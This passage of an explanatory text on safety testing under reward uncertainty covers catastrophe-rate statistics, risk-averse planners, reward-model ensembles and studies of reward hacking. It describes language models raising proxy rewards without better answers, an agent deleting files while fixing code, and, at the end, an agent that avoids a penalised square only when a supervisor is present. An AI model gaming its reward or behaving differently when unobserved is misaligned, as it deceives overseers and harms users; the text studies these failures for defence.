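A robot that always waits would pass every condition in the table, so the designer also has to measure overcaution, for instance as the share of runs in which the robot passes up the best action under the true reward.

If we repeat the test with B as the true reward and the same evidence, a robot that takes the detour gives up 5 points for nothing. No rule could make the robot take the detour only when it is needed, because the evidence is the same in both worlds. To tell the two worlds apart, the robot would have to ask somebody or find new evidence.

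Another world can measure the overcaution that a better rule would avoid. Suppose the robot has watched couriers harmlessly carry parcels through laboratories that contain experiments, so C has almost no weight left. If the robot still takes the detour, it is reacting to a far-fetched candidate.

The catastrophe rate and the refusal rate should both be measured on the same version of the robot. A designer can nearly always reduce catastrophes by making the robot more cautious, or reduce refusals by making it less cautious, so low rates measured at different settings don't show that any one version is both safe and useful.

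### How much 300 clean runs establish

If an agent causes a catastrophe in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs without a catastrophe, the upper limit $p$ on the catastrophe rate is about 1%. A robot with that rate has about an even chance of causing a catastrophe within 70 deliveries. If one of the 300 runs ends in a catastrophe, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe.

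Only runs where the agent meets the hazard should count. If one map in ten has a laboratory on the robot's route, 300 runs contain about 30 visits, and the catastrophe rate per visit could be almost 10%.

The requirement applies to every candidate, so the designer has to do separate runs with each one as the true reward. To be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below 1% under all 20 candidates at once, the designer needs about 600 runs without a catastrophe for each, or 12,000 in total. Testing four different weights for each candidate would take at least four times as many.

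Training adds another source of variation. If a robot learns its policy, 300 runs with one trained robot are weak evidence about the next robot that the same method produces. If three trainings all yield a safe robot, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of trainings that yield a dangerous one is still 63%.

### What hazard grids leave out

Experimenters often report only an agent's average return, which can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose a robot can cross a grid along a ledge or by a safe path. The ledge returns 10 points 99% of the time and −100 when the robot falls, for an average of 8.9. The safe path always returns 8. After 1,000 runs along the ledge, a results table might show 8.9 with a standard error of 0.35, which looks clearly better than 8, although the robot has fallen about ten times. The ledge's average over the worst 5% of runs is −12.

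*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) develops planners for problems like this. Monte-Carlo tree search, a widely used planning method, simulates many possible futures but usually keeps only each action's average return, so it can't distinguish an action that always returns 5 from one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The new planners record the whole spread of returns and choose by CVaR, with a bonus for actions they have tried less often. In tests on planning problems with random outcomes, Trinh and colleagues report that these planners had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophic outcomes where the action with the best average isn't the safest.

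Their planners apply CVaR again at every step, which makes them more cautious than you would expect from the tail percentage. With a 10% tail and a 10% chance of a bad outcome at each of two steps, the planner scores a plan by its value when both steps go badly, which happens only 1% of the time.

Chances of this sort are often uncertain too. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, let a system consider a whole set of outcome probabilities, known as a credal set. Their method gives each training example a weight according to how similar it is to the present case, and adds up the weights to get the amount of evidence $e$. If $\hat p$ is the best estimate of the outcome probabilities, the set contains every $p$ for which

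$$D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how plausible a distribution has to be. If none of the similar examples ended in a crash, this allows any crash probability up to $1-\alpha^{1/e}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 300 similar examples, that is about 1%, as for 300 clean runs. With evidence worth only three examples, it is 63%. The system then guards against the worst distribution in the set, so it becomes more careful in unfamiliar cases. Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning at little cost in average performance.

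Neither approach tests the requirement on candidate rewards, because the designers supply the score of every outcome and the agent is unsure only about what will happen. In the delivery example, the robot knows exactly what will happen in the laboratory. If it plans with the mean reward, every simulated trip through the shortcut returns 3.8, so CVaR over those trips is also 3.8, compared with 3.6 for the detour. The robot would therefore choose the shortcut and could ruin the experiment, even if it avoided every ledge.

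For a single choice like this one, a designer could turn uncertainty about rewards into uncertainty about outcomes by drawing a candidate reward function at random before each simulated trip and scoring the trip with it. The shortcut would then return 10, 8 or −100, and its CVaR at 10% would again be −46. The designer would still need a way to obtain the candidates and their weights.

### Standing in for the true reward of a language model

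Nobody can write down the true reward for a language model's answers, so experimenters use a stronger evaluator in its place. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes how Gao and colleagues did this in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised answers against a smaller reward model. The gold score rose at first, then fell with further optimisation.

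This method can reveal only mistakes that the stronger evaluator doesn't share. If neither model's training data mentioned experiments, both would approve the shortcut, and the test would record a success.

Stand-ins can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which they had used to choose the answers. On school mathematics problems, where a program can check the result, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42. When at least one answer to a problem was correct, one model ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. On open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so answers that scored higher with one model tended to score slightly lower with the other.

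Random errors in a stand-in are also a problem, because they look like errors shared by all the models under test. If the stand-in scores an answer 2 points too low, every model under test seems to score it 2 points too high. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error of an ensemble's average had a variance of 0.625, but measuring it against one noisy stand-in gave an estimate of 1.63. Using two stand-ins with independent errors gave 0.62, though it is hard to show that two real evaluators make independent errors.

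### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble of reward models gives a rough picture of which candidate rewards are consistent with the training data. The members learn from similar comparisons but differ in their starting point or the data they see. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its proxy reward without giving better answers. Afrin and Shihab note that the benefit was clearest when the training comparisons contained errors.

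Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles of reward models protect better against reward hacking when their members are pretrained separately than when they share one pretrained model and differ only in later training. Even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some faults.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases or approximations of a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low scores but pays a price for moving away from the original probabilities, proportional to the KL divergence. If $r$ is the uncertain reward and $\beta$ sets the price, the worst the adversary can do is

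$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If the penalty for changing the probabilities is very large, the adversary leaves them alone and the result is the mean score. As the penalty approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score. When the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

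Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten models, in which eight give an answer a high score and two give it a low score. If the high scores are all 5 and the low scores are both −5, the mean is 3 and the minimum is −5.

| Price $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| 1 | −3.39 | −5.89 |
| 0.1 | −4.84 | −85.89 |

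The adversary raises the combined weight of the two objectors from 20% to about 40% at a penalty of 10, and to more than 99.9% at a penalty of 1. In the latter case, the variance rule gives a score below −5, which no mixture of the ten models could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula can be very sensitive to one low score. However, the variance is hard to estimate, and they put its typical relative error at about 71% with five models.

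For the delivery robot, the formula can make a loss count for much more than its weight would suggest. The robot stays out of the laboratory as long as C's weight is at least 0.0014% with $\beta = 10$, or about 1.5% with $\beta = 50$. This protection depends on C's loss of 100 having the right scale, which a reward model trained on comparisons may not learn.

A Bayesian calculation can lead to the opposite result. If $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability that an answer is optimal, averaging over the uncertain reward gives

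$$\tilde r = \beta \ln E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which is never below the mean. In the ten-model example with $\beta = 1$, this is 4.78, so the two objections hardly matter. Hahami and colleagues regard this as the right use of an uncertain reward for someone with no concern about robustness. The caution comes from adding the adversary, and the size of $\beta$ is a choice about how much risk to accept.

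They suggest using the same $\beta$ as for the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its reference policy, but they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes. The safety requirement gives no reason to link them, and if they are linked, a designer who wants the model to change a lot in training has to accept a very pessimistic reward, while one who keeps the model close to the reference policy gets a reward near the mean.

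### Members that share an error don't disagree about it

Suppose five reward models were trained only on buildings without experiments, and all of them give the shortcut a score of 9. The mean and the minimum are both 9 and the variance is zero, so the shortcut passes under every method of combining the scores.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. They write the score from model $j$ as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e_j$ is the model's error, leaving aside any constant that the model adds to the scores of all answers to the same question. Raising $q$ by some amount and lowering every $e_j$ by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. For example, five models would all give an answer a score of 9 if it were worth 9 and they made no error, or if it were worth −100 and each model overrated it by 109.

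In practice, models share some errors and not others. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error of $J$ models is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the average error has a variance of $0.625\sigma^2$, about the same as with 1.6 models whose errors are independent. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below $0.5\sigma^2$, so even an unlimited number would do no better than two independent ones. As the correlation rises, the variance of the average error grows and the disagreement shrinks, so a designer who watches only the disagreement would think the ensemble was becoming more reliable.

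Searching for high-scoring answers makes the remaining error more harmful, because it tends to select answers that the ensemble scores too highly. Suppose a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the models' errors have light tails and their average has variance $v$, the expected overestimate for the chosen answer is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 answers, this bound is 2.63 for one model and 2.08 for the four models above. Adding more such models cannot reduce it below 1.86.

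Afrin and Shihab measured how much reward models from three families share errors, using a separate stand-in for the true reward. A panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, though errors in the stand-in make this figure somewhat too low. Going from one model to four reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's reward from 1.19 to 0.80 with one answer generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The chosen answer's shortfall from the best available answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively.

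A more careful comparison used mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models. With all five models and 32 answers per problem, selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the minimum score and by the mean minus an uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, and the best single model reached 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

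These results give little reason to expect that a cleverer way of combining the scores would help much. However, they come from a very small language model that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are also ordinary errors, and a rule that makes no difference to the average could still matter for rare catastrophes.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound on the overestimate that doesn't assume normally distributed errors but does require two stand-ins and independent test data. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the bound was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful bound would require roughly 100,000 pairs.

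### Choosing new data by disagreement

Ensemble disagreement might still help designers decide where to ask people for more comparisons. Afrin and Shihab tried a version of this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They selected the questions on which an ensemble disagreed most in one arm and the same number of questions at random in the other. The ensemble's mean supplied the preferences in both arms.

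They repeated the experiment with three training seeds, and a separate evaluator scored the trained models. Selecting by disagreement raised the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The researchers conclude that this neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. Their two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs, so even a large and consistent gain could not have reached statistical significance.

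An earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving in 2022 gives more reason for doubt. Choosing data by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. All the ensemble members had started from the same language model.

### Whether early caution can backfire

Developers often train a language model first on a fixed set of comparisons and then against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that more caution in the first stage can lead to more reward hacking in the second. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty for departing from a reference model. They then trained each version against the average score of three smaller reward models, using accuracy on school mathematics problems as a proxy for the true reward.

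Reward hacking was measured by dividing the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the gap between them whenever the proxy was ahead. The total was 31.1 at the lowest penalty, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues used three settings and one family of models, and they report no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also increased with the penalty in the first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution.

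The measure is questionable. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, and the total leaves out those periods. At the lowest penalty, the gap once reached about −3 million. The formula could produce a value this extreme if the starting accuracy was zero, because it would then divide by a tiny constant.

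Their explanation doesn't fit the evidence well either. They propose that a stronger penalty narrows the spread of answers, which the second stage then exploits. But the measured spread was almost the same at all three settings, and their own proof shows that it increases with the penalty. Repeating a catastrophe test after each stage of training would still be sensible, since a test run before the second stage can't detect what that stage changes.

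### Requiring several models to agree

DPO has no separate reward model to replicate, but it can still use an ensemble. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one language model on each. Their method, PEPO, then favours answers to which all the models give high probability. Apart from a correction for each question, PEPO makes the probability of an answer proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it.

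Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 10%, 30% and 10%, and rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 20%, 60% and 20%. The answer that both models gave 30% is now more likely than either model's favourite.

The system draws an answer from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any model gives that answer, divided by the value from the model it was drawn from. In this example it accepts half the time. It needs more attempts when the models disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could say it doesn't know after too many failed attempts, so disagreement among the models would lead it to abstain.

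PEPO's average shortfall from a given policy provably depends on how well the data cover the answers that policy would choose, whereas ordinary DPO needs good coverage of every answer. If a good policy always chooses an answer that makes up 1% of the data, the coverage factor for PEPO is 100, however rare the other answers are. The proof covers only finite lists of questions and answers, and it bounds the average reward, not the probability of a catastrophe.

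The bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, as $e^{R_{\max}}$. For a range of 100, this factor is about $10^{43}$, far larger than any dataset. This kind of guarantee is therefore least informative when some answers are much worse than others, as in the laboratory.

Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers. With Llama, PEPO beat the original model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two rival methods. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few rounds of training, then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. Two or three models were enough. In two of the three model families, adding more made the results worse because each model had less data to learn from.

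A win rate can't show whether PEPO prevents catastrophes. If one answer in 1,000 were catastrophic, the win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, much less than its standard error of more than 1 point. PEPO would help if one part of the data contained warnings about a hazard and the model trained on that part learned to avoid it, because a low probability from one model is enough to suppress an answer.

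### Agents that use real tools

Some language models now act as agents that run software or send messages on a person's behalf. An evaluation can check whether such an agent completed its task and separately record any harmful action that nobody requested, which is the same separation a gridworld test needs. An agent that fixes a program but deletes somebody's files along the way would pass on the task and fail on safety.

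The record of harmful actions wouldn't show what caused them. The agent may have had no candidate reward under which the files mattered, or it may have had one that the other candidates outweighed. It may also have failed to foresee that its command would delete the files, which would be an error about the world rather than the reward. A record with no harmful actions is just as hard to interpret, because the agent's candidates may never have disagreed on the tasks.

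Designers would have to create reward disagreement to test it directly. They could remove every training comparison that involves a particular kind of damage, train an ensemble on the rest, and use a program to detect the damage during the test. They could then restore the missing comparisons to one member's training data at a time and see how many members must penalize the damage to stop the agent. This would work for an ensemble of separate reward models because the designers can count its members. But a single network may represent several accounts of what people want, and nobody knows how to measure reliably how much weight each one has.

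Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent loses points for crossing a certain square only when a supervisor is present. The agent can see the supervisor, so it can learn to avoid the square under supervision and cross it otherwise. They compare this to the diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests. If the agent stayed off the square in 300 tests with the supervisor present, the designer would still have no evidence about what it does when the supervisor is away.
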